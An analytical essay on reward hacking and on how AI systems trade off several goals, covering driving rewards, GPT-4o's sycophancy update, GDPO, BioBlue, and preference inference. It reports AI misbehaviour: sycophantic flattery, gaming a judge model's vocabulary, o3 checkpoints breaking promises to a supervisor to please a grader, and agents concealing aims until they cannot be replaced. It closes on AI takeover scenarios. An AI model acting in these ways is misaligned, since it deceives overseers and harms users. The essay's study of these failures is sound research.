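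*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) examined 15,247 training episodes in 15 simulated environments and found that reward hacking depended strongly on how closely the reward matched the true objective and how often the agent received rewards. Greater capability can also reduce reward hacking. In *SpecBench* (2026), a test of language models that write software, stronger models had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests, though even the strongest had a gap.

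### Weights in published driving rewards

Pan and colleagues made their proxies flawed on purpose, but Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for flaws in rewards that other researchers had meant to work well. They had enough detail about nine published rewards to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine scored the crash higher than staying parked.

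The remaining two ranked the parked car above a certain crash, but they accepted far too much risk. Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before each reward would favour leaving it parked. None of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would approve of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.)

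These calculations show that researchers can include collisions in a reward and still give them much too little weight. The calculations concern only the reward formulas, so they do not establish that the trained cars crashed on purpose.

The designers of eight rewards told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen them. All eight had adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. This method tends to produce weights that suit an unskilled driver, as a simplified example shows. Suppose staying parked is worth 0, a completed trip is worth 1 and a crash is worth −c. The agent prefers driving to staying parked if

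chance of a crash < 1 / (1 + c)

With a crash penalty of c = 1, the agent will drive even if it crashes on nearly half its trips. To make it stay parked whenever it would crash more than once in 100,000 trips, c has to be 99,999. But a beginner that crashes on every second trip would then learn never to move, so the designer has to lower c to let it practise. Once the agent drives well, the low penalty is no longer needed for practice, and it lets the agent accept a higher risk of crashing to save a little time. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

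An agent can also neglect one goal without being a better optimiser. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars on a popular reward that adds up separate terms for speed, position and direction. When they quadrupled the amount of data in each training update, the average driving score fell from 34 to 2. On many routes the car hardly drove, so it earned high rewards for position and direction but low rewards for speed.

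The agent had not found the highest total, although its behaviour looks like min-maxing. It was stuck in a *local optimum*, where every small change lowers the reward even though a much better policy exists elsewhere. Jaeger and colleagues then replaced the sum with a reward for progress along the route. They multiplied this reward by penalty factors for minor violations and stopped it after a collision. With the new reward, the same increase in data raised the score from 21 to 38.

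## Language models trained or tested on several goals at once

The simulated car that hardly drove neglected one of its goals without reaching the highest total. Language models can do this too, so when one goal suffers, we need to find out why. If the developers changed the rewards or their weights, the model may be optimising for a different sum. If the rewards and weights stayed the same and a more capable model found a plan with a higher total, it has min-maxed in the strict sense, like the workshop agent that learned to order its own material. If another available plan was better for every goal, the model has failed to optimise.

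OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a model that has learned to predict text, trains it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Other developers also reward a particular format or length. The choice of signals and their relative weights affect how the finished model behaves, although a model trained on a reward need not value that reward itself.

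### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

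A new reward can weaken an old one even if nobody lowers the old one's weight. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and the ratings have a weight of w, the totals are

candid: 0.8 + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.9w

The flattering answer has the higher total once w is above 0.5, even though the candid answer still scores 0.2 higher on the primary reward.

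OpenAI's tests before the release covered mathematics, coding, general chat and safety, and the results mostly looked good, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. However, such comparisons partly rely on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the new reward had trained the model to earn, so a good result was weak evidence that the model wasn't earning it through flattery.

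Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the positive numbers over their impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. On the Sunday after the release, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Adding the new reward changed the weights, because it raised that reward's weight from zero. OpenAI restored the old version and planned to change the weights again. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Memory may have contributed differently, by giving the model more ways to please a user it remembers. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not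 publish a comparison in which only the new reward changed, so its explanation is plausible but hard to check from outside.

### Adding a third reward

*GDPO* includes a similar comparison with different goals. Researchers at NVIDIA trained an open model with 7 billion parameters to write programs. One reward was for passing tests and another for keeping a fully correct answer within a length limit. They then repeated the training with a third reward for code that runs without errors.

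With GRPO, the common training method from the section on extremes, the new reward cut the share of programs that crashed or failed to compile from 14.1% to 3.9% on one set of problems. But the share of answers over the length limit rose from 14.2% to 19.3%. The length reward was still in place, but it now competed with the new one. Overlong answers became more common on three of the four problem sets and slightly less common on the fourth.

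### Short answers and correct answers

The NVIDIA researchers also trained three models to solve mathematics problems. An answer earned 1 point for being correct and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows the results on problems from the AIME, a difficult competition for American high-school students. GDPO, the researchers' own method, rescales the rewards separately before adding them.

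| Model | Accuracy before training | After GRPO | After GDPO | Over the limit before training | After GRPO | After GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

All three models became less accurate on the AIME under both methods. On two other problem sets, where fewer answers had initially been too long, all three became more accurate. The length reward therefore seems to have reduced accuracy mainly on problems where the models needed long reasoning.

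The researchers tried to protect accuracy by lowering the weight on length. For the 7-billion-parameter model, cutting that weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by less than 1.5 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. The researchers concluded that a model often concentrates on the easier reward whatever the weights are.

We should also expect much of this from a model that is good at maximising the sum. With GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.835 length points per AIME answer and lost 0.052 correctness points. With equal weights, its average total rose from 0.70 to 1.48. The weight on length would have to fall to about 0.06 before this trade stopped raising the total. The calculation is rough, because the model trained on other problems and both methods rescale the rewards, but a weight of 0.5 is far above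 the threshold.

It may also explain why the lowest weight had a visible effect. Suppose that on a hard problem, a long answer is 30 percentage points more likely to be correct than a short one. The short answer then has the higher expected total at a length weight of 0.5, but the long answer does at 0.25.

But some of the lost accuracy was not needed to shorten the answers. For every model in the table, GDPO gave higher accuracy and fewer overlong answers than GRPO did with the same two rewards.

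The smallest model showed the same pattern during training. Under both methods, it earned nearly all the length points within about 100 training steps, while its correctness score fell. With GDPO, correctness then recovered and length stayed under control, so the early loss was not necessary. With GRPO, correctness started to fall again after about 400 steps.

### What normalising the total does to each reward

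GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's total rewards, which can hide how many goals an answer has met. Suppose a model writes two answers, and the first is neither correct nor short.

| Second answer | Totals | Training signal with GRPO | Training signal with GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short but wrong | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| Short and correct | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

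With GRPO, the model gets the same push towards a short, wrong answer as towards a short, correct one. GDPO normalises correctness and length separately, so an answer that improves on both gets twice the push. (It then rescales the signals across a larger batch, which the table leaves out.)

*GDPO* gives another example that does not work as described. Three answers each score 1 in total, two of them on one reward and the third on the other. For instance, two might be correct but long and the third short but wrong. GRPO gets no training signal from this group because the totals are equal. GDPO gets none either, although the paper says it would. The normalised rewards are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for correctness and the opposite for length, so with equal weights they cancel, and neither method would teach the model to prefer the correct answers.

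With separate normalisation, the relative weight of the goals also varies from group to group. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, 8 of them correct, and all are short except one correct answer. With GRPO, the long correct answer and the short wrong answers all have a total score of 1, and each gets a signal of −0.85. With GDPO, the short wrong answers get −0.72 and the long correct answer gets −2.78. Only one answer in this group breaks the length limit, so the length scores have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it makes that violation count heavily.

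This may partly explain why models trained with GDPO hardly ever exceeded the limit. It also means equal weights on the normalised rewards do not give a fixed exchange rate between correctness and brevity.

Sometimes a reward falls to its minimum for no benefit. The NVIDIA researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to use software tools, with one reward for making the right requests and another for writing them in the required format. They also tested a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The results on a standard test, averaged over five runs, were as follows.

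| Training method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The model that scored 0% on format had failed to learn that task and gained no accuracy in exchange. The 0% alone would not show this, but ordinary GRPO and GDPO both did better on accuracy as well as format.

For mathematics, the researchers found that changing the length reward worked better than changing its weight. They gave the point for length only to correct answers, so a short, wrong answer scores 0, a long, correct one scores 1 and a short, correct one scores 2. With this reward and GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.7% on the AIME, up from 55.4% before training, and 12.3% of its answers were too long. With GRPO, it reached 53.3%, and 29.2% of its answers were too long. Lowering the weight on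 length also had a steadier effect after this change.

### Balancing goals over 100 turns

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple text simulations without further training. Each model played each simulation ten times, with 100 turns per run. On every turn, it could see its earlier actions and a separate score for each goal, but no total.

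| Simulation | What the model had to do | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Harvest potatoes steadily while leaving enough to regrow | GPT-4o mini harvested too little and Claude too much |
| One level | Keep one bodily level near a target despite random changes | Very little |
| Two levels | Keep two independent levels near their targets | Both models pushed one level far above its target |
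| Two totals | Divide up to 10 units a turn between two goals with diminishing returns | Both models put everything into one goal |

The paper gives examples of failures but no failure rates. Some runs went well to the end, and in many others the model behaved sensibly for tens of turns before failing. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add that a model usually did not recover once it had started to fail.

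In one run of the two-totals simulation, Claude divided its first few harvests fairly evenly. By turn 11 it was putting all 10 units into the first goal, and it was still doing so at turn 100. The totals started at 110 and 120 and ended at 1,076 and 154.

This was a mistake under the scoring rules, although it looks very much like min-maxing. Each goal's score was a logarithm of its total. On the last turn, the 10 units earned 0.9 points for the first goal, when they would have earned 6.3 for the second. The model also received a separate score of −460 on that turn for the gap between the totals. Over the whole run, its harvests earned about 254 points. Ending with equal totals would have earned about 337 and avoided nearly all the penalties.

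In one run of the two-levels simulation, GPT-4o mini kept the first level close to its target but consumed more and more of the resource that raised the second. On turn 99 it consumed 325 units, although the second level was already more than 10,000 above its target. It earned 325 points for the consumption and lost about 110,000 for exceeding the target.

Min-maxing requires a trade-off, and this simulation had none between the two levels. The levels were independent and the resources were unlimited, so excess on one level did not help the other. If the model had been maximising only the points for consumption, it should have consumed huge amounts of both resources from the first turn.

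Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several possible causes without claiming to know the mechanism. One is that developers train language models on linear sums of rewards, which favour corner solutions. They cite a 2022 Anthropic paper that combined helpfulness and harmlessness with linear weights. But accepting the huge penalties would not have maximised even a linear sum of these scores. A linear objective also doesn't explain why the models made balanced choices at first and drifted away from them later.

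Another suggestion is that the models copied patterns in their own earlier actions. In one run that fits this very well, GPT-4o mini divided its 10 units between the two goals as 5 and 5, then 4 and 6, 3 and 7, 2 and 8, 1 and 9, and 0 and 10. It could not continue the sequence, and it chose that last split for the rest of the run. In the run with the excessive consumption, the amounts also tended to rise by 5 at a time.

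*UltraHorizon* (2025) found a similar problem in other long tasks, where agents kept to early habits and assumptions instead of adapting. In three environments, the outputs of one model, GLM-4.5, also became less varied as a run went on. Less variety could equally mean a model is sticking to a good strategy it has found, so the direct examination of the agents' actions is better evidence.

In the run that ended with 0 and 10, GPT-4o mini had been told that balancing the two goals was beneficial. This hint improved results considerably but did not prevent every failure. It added no new reward and only spelled out a consequence of the diminishing returns, so the improvement suggests that the models often had not worked out the best plan or had lost track of it.

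Even the sustainability simulation, in which the models didn't drop a goal, fits this explanation. GPT-4o mini let the stock of potatoes reach its maximum of 20 and then repeatedly harvested 2, 3 and 4. Harvesting 5 every turn would have been better for both goals, because it would have given more potatoes and a steadier harvest without reducing the stock.

### Do more capable models balance goals better?

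A more capable optimiser should fail to optimise less often and min-max more often. In the *BioBlue* simulations, the balanced plan has the highest total, so a better optimiser should do better on every goal. If an extreme plan has the highest total, a better optimiser should neglect a goal more thoroughly.

A direct test would keep the rewards and weights fixed, vary only the model's capability and record each goal separately. The AIME experiment comes fairly close, because the two DeepSeek models trained on the same rewards. With GRPO, the smaller model lost 22% of its original accuracy and the larger one lost 9%. With GDPO, the smaller lost about 1% and the larger about 4%. Which model lost more accuracy therefore depended on the training method, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

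Tests of long tasks give some support to the idea that stronger models cope better. Pihlakas and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, in which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had language models run a simulated vending-machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs, with models misreading delivery schedules, forgetting orders or getting stuck in irrelevant loops. These are mostly failures to keep track of a task, which greater capability should reduce. The smaller gaps that *SpecBench* found in stronger coding models also lend some support to this idea.

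Better search can also raise a score without improving the work behind it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system for finding defects, in which a language model judged the explanations. A revised prompt raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0% because they now used vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. This was reward hacking rather than min-maxing, because the system sacrificed no goal.

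Tasks in which profit competes with safety are closer to the workshop example. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight language models on 828 cases in simulated economic settings. The pressure to act unsafely came from a user's request, other participants or the agent's own performance target. All eight committed violations, at overall rates between 8.5% and 40.6%. Those rates combine the three kinds of pressure, so they do not show how often a model gave up safety to meet its own target. The models also differ in their training, so the gap between the best and the worst cannot be attributed to capability alone.

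## Why the result looks like a change of values

People often infer what others value from what they choose, but this depends on knowing the options. If a shopper buys tea when coffee costs the same, we infer that the shopper prefers tea. We can't infer this if the shop had run out of coffee.

Suppose the workshop agent gives an item a weight of 1 and an inspection 3. An observer sees only the work schedule, which lists how the agent spends its 100 hours. When the agent can make 2 items an hour, it spends every hour on inspections. It gives up 2 items for each inspection, so the observer correctly infers that an inspection is worth at least 2 items to it.

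Then the machines speed up to 4 items an hour, and the agent switches entirely to production. The observer's conclusion now depends on what they believe about the machines.

| Observer's belief | Inference from the new schedule | Combined with the old schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Still 2 items an hour | An inspection is worth at most 2 items | The agent's values have changed, unless an inspection was worth exactly 2 items all along |
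| Now 4 items an hour | An inspection is worth at most 4 items | An inspection is worth between 2 and 4 items, and nothing suggests a change |

A constant value of 3 explains both schedules. The first observer reasoned correctly from a false belief about how much the agent can make in an hour.

An observer may need to know both the agent's speed and the shape of its utility terms to tell that its weights have not changed. When the square-root agent went from 1 item an hour to 9, its inspections fell from 50 to 10, although their weight stayed the same. An observer who knew that the terms were square roots but was unaware of the new speed would infer that the weight had fallen to a third. One who knew the speed but assumed that the terms were logarithms would infer that it had fallen to a ninth, because speed alone does not change how a logarithmic agent divides its hours.

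An observer can also make the opposite mistake and conclude from an unchanged schedule that the agent's values haven't changed. If the linear agent's weight on inspections falls from 3 to 1.5 while its machines slow from 2 items an hour to 1, it still inspects for all 100 hours.

### Tastes, prices and skills

Economists have argued about the same problem in people. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people. They said that when behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes.

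Many of the prices Stigler and Becker had in mind are *shadow prices* rather than market prices. In their model, a household uses goods, time and skill to produce the things it ultimately wants, and the shadow price of each is the cost of producing one more unit. People who listen to a lot of good music often come to want more of it, which looks like a change of taste. Stigler and Becker argue instead that listening builds skill, so the listener gets more appreciation from each hour. The shadow price of appreciation falls, and the listener consumes more of it. The hours spent listening may rise or fall, and are more likely to rise if demand for appreciation is elastic. Similarly, a faster agent in the workshop moves hours to production only if its elasticity of substitution is above 1.

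Stigler and Becker suppose the opposite for heroin, that past use makes euphoria more expensive to produce. If demand for euphoria is inelastic enough, users can take more heroin over time while getting less euphoria from it, without any change in their tastes.

Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody can prove this thesis directly, and asked readers to judge it by how much it explains. They called appeals to different or unstable tastes "a convenient crutch to lean on when the analysis has bogged down".

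The philosophers Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) reply in *Preference Change* that either side can use the crutch. They distinguish *fundamental* preferences from those a person derives from them using information. Someone who learns which of two lottery tickets will win comes to prefer that ticket, but has always preferred winning. Similarly, the workshop agent's preference for an hour of production over an hour of inspection is derived, and it reverses when the machines speed up. Its preferences between amounts of items and inspections are fundamental and stay the same.

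Strohmaier and Messerli accept that a model with stable tastes can often fit the facts, but they doubt it is always the best explanation. They hold that preferences are brain states, and heroin interferes with the brain, so it would be surprising if heavy use left every fundamental preference unchanged. The stable-taste model also has to assume a hidden commodity called euphoria and how elastic the demand for it is. They quote the philosopher Richard Bradley's objection that such assumptions may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace.

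Dietrich and List (2011) point out that standard models of rational choice do not allow for genuine preference change. Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares three models. In the first, only information changes; in the second, prior beliefs can change too; and in the third, fundamental desires can also change. The first model is enough to describe an agent that discovers material in the back room, but describing an agent whose weights have changed requires the third.

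The critics' reply is strongest when somebody invents a hidden price after the fact to save the assumption of stable tastes. In the workshop, anyone can measure the price by counting how many items the machines make in an hour. Attributing an agent's behaviour to a gain in capability is reasonable when there is separate evidence of the gain and the gain is large enough to explain the behaviour.

### Why more observation may not settle it

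So far the observer has assumed that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. The observer sees only the resulting policy:

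p(R) = policy

For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. A workshop agent that makes items all day might be a competent maximiser that values an inspection at 3 items. It might want nothing and follow a routine. It might want to do exactly what it does at each moment, or it might hate doing so and always choose the worst available action by its own values. All of these agents would behave identically in every situation, so we could not tell them apart by watching for longer.

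Scientists usually resolve such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They argue that absurd pairs, such as the agent that wants nothing, are among the simplest, and that the pair we would consider reasonable is more complex. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length, so we cannot use simplicity to tell whether the agent likes or dislikes inspections. Part of the argument is semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

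People can still infer one another's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is because people share assumptions about what people want and how they make mistakes, which observation alone could not supply. For a machine, some of the missing information may come from its design. The workshop's owner can read the program that searches for the best plan. Nobody can yet read a large neural network in that way, so the tests below assume that the agent is reasonably competent.

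### Other reasons why a goal may lose out

Developers can change an agent's weights by training it further. OpenAI did something like this to GPT-4o when it added a reward based on users' ratings. If further training lowers the workshop agent's weight on inspections from 3 to 1, the agent will stop doing inspections even if its machines are no faster than before.

An agent might also revise its own values. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes how an agent can come to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, which replaces many separate moral intuitions with a concern for welfare. The workshop agent might decide that items and inspections matter only because they keep the business running. It would then inspect just enough to prevent costly breakdowns, and would no longer care about injuries that did not interrupt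 the work.

Ngo expects agents to balance simplicity against *conservatism*, the wish to preserve their existing values. He also suggests that if an agent merges all but one of its values into a single broad one, the remaining value may look needlessly complicated, and further training might remove it. From the outside, this would look much like min-maxing, but the agent would have lost the value rather than sacrificed it for another.

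Ngo also suggests that an AI's values could shift while its behaviour stays the same, because good behaviour has become a means to some other end. A min-maxing agent's behaviour changes while its values stay the same. Ngo's account is mostly conjecture about future systems, and he thinks AIs may systematise their values less than people do.

Sometimes the agent never had the goal that people thought it had. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that learned to run to the right through a video-game level instead of collecting the coin it was rewarded for. The coin had always been at the right-hand end in training, so the two goals led to the same behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the program ran past it. Its goal had not changed, but running to the right no longer meant collecting the coin.

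Finally, an agent may conceal its aims, as in Arbital's treacherous turn. A workshop agent that cares only about items might carry out inspections until the owner can no longer replace it, and then stop.

### Tests that separate the explanations

The simplest test of whether the capable agent's values have changed is to give it its old options back. If the owner limits the machines to 2 items an hour again, an agent that still values an inspection at 3 items will go back to inspecting, but one that now values an inspection at 1 item will not.

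Economists use a related consistency check, which Strohmaier and Messerli trace to work by Paul Samuelson in 1938. If an agent picks one plan when another is available, it should not later pick the other while the first is still available. In the workshop, the agent first chose 100 inspections when it could have had 200 items. At the higher speed it chose 400 items, which is consistent with its first choice because 400 items were not available before.

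But passing this check is weak evidence that the agent's values stayed the same. An agent that had stopped caring about inspections would also choose 400 items and pass. As long as the agent wastes no hours, every plan that includes items at 4 an hour was impossible under the old limit, so no choice could fail the check. To find out whether the agent's values changed, the owner has to restore the old limit. If the agent then picks 200 items over 100 inspections, it has reversed a choice it made from the same options, which greater capability cannot explain.

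Restoring one old limit may not reveal a small change in the weights. If the weight on inspections had fallen from 3 to 2.5, the agent would still go back to inspecting when production was limited to 2 items an hour. The owner can find the weight more exactly by trying several production speeds and noting where the agent switches to production, which happens at 3 items an hour if the weight is still 3 and at 2.5 if it has fallen to 2.5.

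An agent's behaviour also depends on the totals it starts with. Suppose an agent maximises the square root of its lifetime items plus the square root of its lifetime inspections. At 1 item an hour, it divided 100 hours evenly between making items and inspecting. A copy then runs for 100 hours at 9 items an hour and finishes with 810 items and 10 inspections. If the owner returns the copy to the old speed for another 100 hours, it will spend all of them inspecting, because it already has far more items than inspections. An observer might think that it had come to care more about safety. A fair test would start from the same totals as the original run.

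The next table shows how the tests apply to each explanation.

| Explanation | Example in the workshop | With its old options back | A more specific test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, greater capability | An inspection is still worth 3 items | It inspects again | Find the speed at which it switches, which should still be 3 |
| Weights changed by training | An inspection is now worth 1 item | It makes items | Compare versions from before and after the training at the same speed |
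| Values revised by reflection | Inspections matter only if they prevent stoppages | It inspects only to prevent stoppages | Offer it inspections that prevent injuries but no stoppages |
| A goal nobody intended | It always valued entries in the inspection log | It inspects again if it can get entries no other way | Offer it log entries without inspections |
| A concealed aim | It inspected only to avoid being replaced | It may inspect again if it suspects a test | Change what it believes about who controls its future |

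Restoring the agent's old options is most useful as a test for changed weights. The test cannot distinguish min-maxing from an unintended goal, since the agent's values are fixed in both cases, and an agent that conceals its aims could pass on purpose. The agent must also believe that the restored limit is real. If it expects the limit to end tomorrow, it may use today to prepare.

### Whether trained networks have fixed weights

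All of this assumes that the system has a weight for each goal. A scheduling program that calculates the best plan from a written formula has these weights. A neural network trained on rewards may not, because training strengthens whatever in the network produced well-rewarded behaviour, without necessarily leaving a copy of the reward formula inside it. The program that ran past the coin is an example.

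Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in language models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 or a ceramic coffee mug. They gave each outcome o an average utility μ(o) and a variance σ²(o), and modelled the chance that a model prefers x to y as

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts the scaled difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula fitted the choices of more capable models better. Across models, the error of the fit had a correlation of about −0.77 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow, including some that nobody intended. One result implied that a model would trade two lives in Norway for one in Tanzania.

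A good fit shows that a model's answers are consistent with one another, as a maximiser's should be, but not that the model acts to maximise anything. It also does not show that weights stay fixed as capability grows, because each point in the comparison is a different model. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' values become more alike as the models get larger, so some values must differ between small and large models. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias in new situations as well. Both findings suggest that language models' utilities can change with training.

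The weights can also depend on the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models the same kinds of question while they wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no such task. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes mostly held, but the exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47. In the workshop, a shift of that size could reduce the weight on inspections from 3 to 1.2. An agent making 2 items an hour would then abandon inspections because it was writing a different kind of document, without having become more capable or been trained further.

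A separate experiment in the same paper, on which countries models favour, found significant differences between contexts in 37% of 300 comparisons. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least sensitive to context, with significant differences in 15 of its 60 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with 33 of 60. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the results give no sign that more capable models' preferences depend less on context.

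One could keep the utility function fixed by making the context part of the outcome, so that "an inspection while writing a news article" and "an inspection while writing a Reddit post" are separate goods. This resembles Stigler and Becker's strategy and has the drawback that Strohmaier and Messerli describe. With enough separate goods, a fixed function can fit almost anything and so predicts very little about a new situation. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes a compromise, in which training gives a model a stable core, and the context and the model's reasoning determine which values it expresses. If so, an observer has to measure a whole distribution of weights before judging whether it has changed.

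Even a consistent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models and could predict 94.4% of held-out choices. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the models were directly asked for effort, judges preferred that work 76.8% of the time, which shows that the models could do better.

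The models might not have believed in the sponsor, or might not connect an imagined prize with how well they write. Still, an agent that maximised its stated utilities should have tried harder for the prizes it ranked highly. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made twenty models carry out the tasks they chose, so it didn't rely on statements alone. It found that all twenty like explaining concepts and troubleshooting, among other shared preferences. So models have some preferences that affect what they do, although liking certain tasks is very different from having a set of weights on outcomes in the world.

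### Reward-seeking that grows during training

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested directly whether a model's aims changed during training. They studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They wanted to know how far each version was *reward-seeking*, meaning that its behaviour depended on what it believed its grader would reward. (The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers.)

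A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader and developers agree, so ordinary observation cannot distinguish them. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents described both parties because a model that learns only what its grader likes may infer that its developers like the same thing.

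In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

If the later version had only become better at the task, it should have broken the promise more often whatever the grader wanted. Instead, it did so more often under one belief about what the grader wanted and less often under the other. The later version might have been better at absorbing the documents, but a separate test makes this explanation less likely. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader when its coding-style preferences conflicted with someone else's. Their choices changed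 much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

This is good evidence that training changed what the model responded to as well as what it could do. But it comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the rise was smaller or uncertain in some of those tasks. The method also cannot establish whether approval is a model's end goal or a means to another goal, so it only partly solves the problem of concealed aims. Højmark and colleagues add that future models might notice that somebody has altered their beliefs.

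Developers usually make a language model more capable by training it further, and that training often changes its values too. Even the agents that parked a car on the ramp were separate networks trained on the same reward, rather than one agent that grew more capable. A cleaner example would be a model that gets new tools or more time to think while its network stays the same. If it then dropped a goal, further training could not be the cause, though a change of context still could be.

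### Whether the difference matters to the people harmed

A machine without a blade guard injures a worker just as badly whether the agent stopped caring about inspections or still cares about them but values something else more.

Whether the agent's values have changed affects what would prevent the next injury. An owner who thinks they have changed may retrain the agent until an inspection is worth 3 items again. If the weight was 3 all along, this achieves nothing. At 4 items an hour, the agent inspects only if the weight is above 4, and if the machines later reach 6 items an hour, the weight has to be above 6.

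The weight on inspection also affects how many extra items it would take to persuade the agent to inspect. At 4 items an hour, an agent with a weight of 3 loses only 1 unit of utility for each hour it spends inspecting instead of producing. Offering it slightly more than one extra item per inspection would restore all 100 inspections. An agent with a weight of zero would want more than 4 items for each.

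How far the workers can trust the agent's record also depends on whether its weights changed. If training changed them, its earlier inspections may have been good evidence of what it valued then, and the owner should look for the cause. If the weights were fixed, its good record at 2 items an hour was never evidence of what it would do at 4 an hour.

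## Would an AI with a small concern for humans spare them?

Suppose a very capable AI takes control of the world. It cares very slightly about people, but nearly all its goals have nothing to do with them. Min-maxing is a reason to expect that it would let people die whenever their land, air or sunlight could serve its other goals better. But people need so little, compared with everything such an AI could use, that even this slight concern might be enough to save them.

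Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect an AI with a small concern for humans to kill everyone. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

### Why the size of the Solar System does not help

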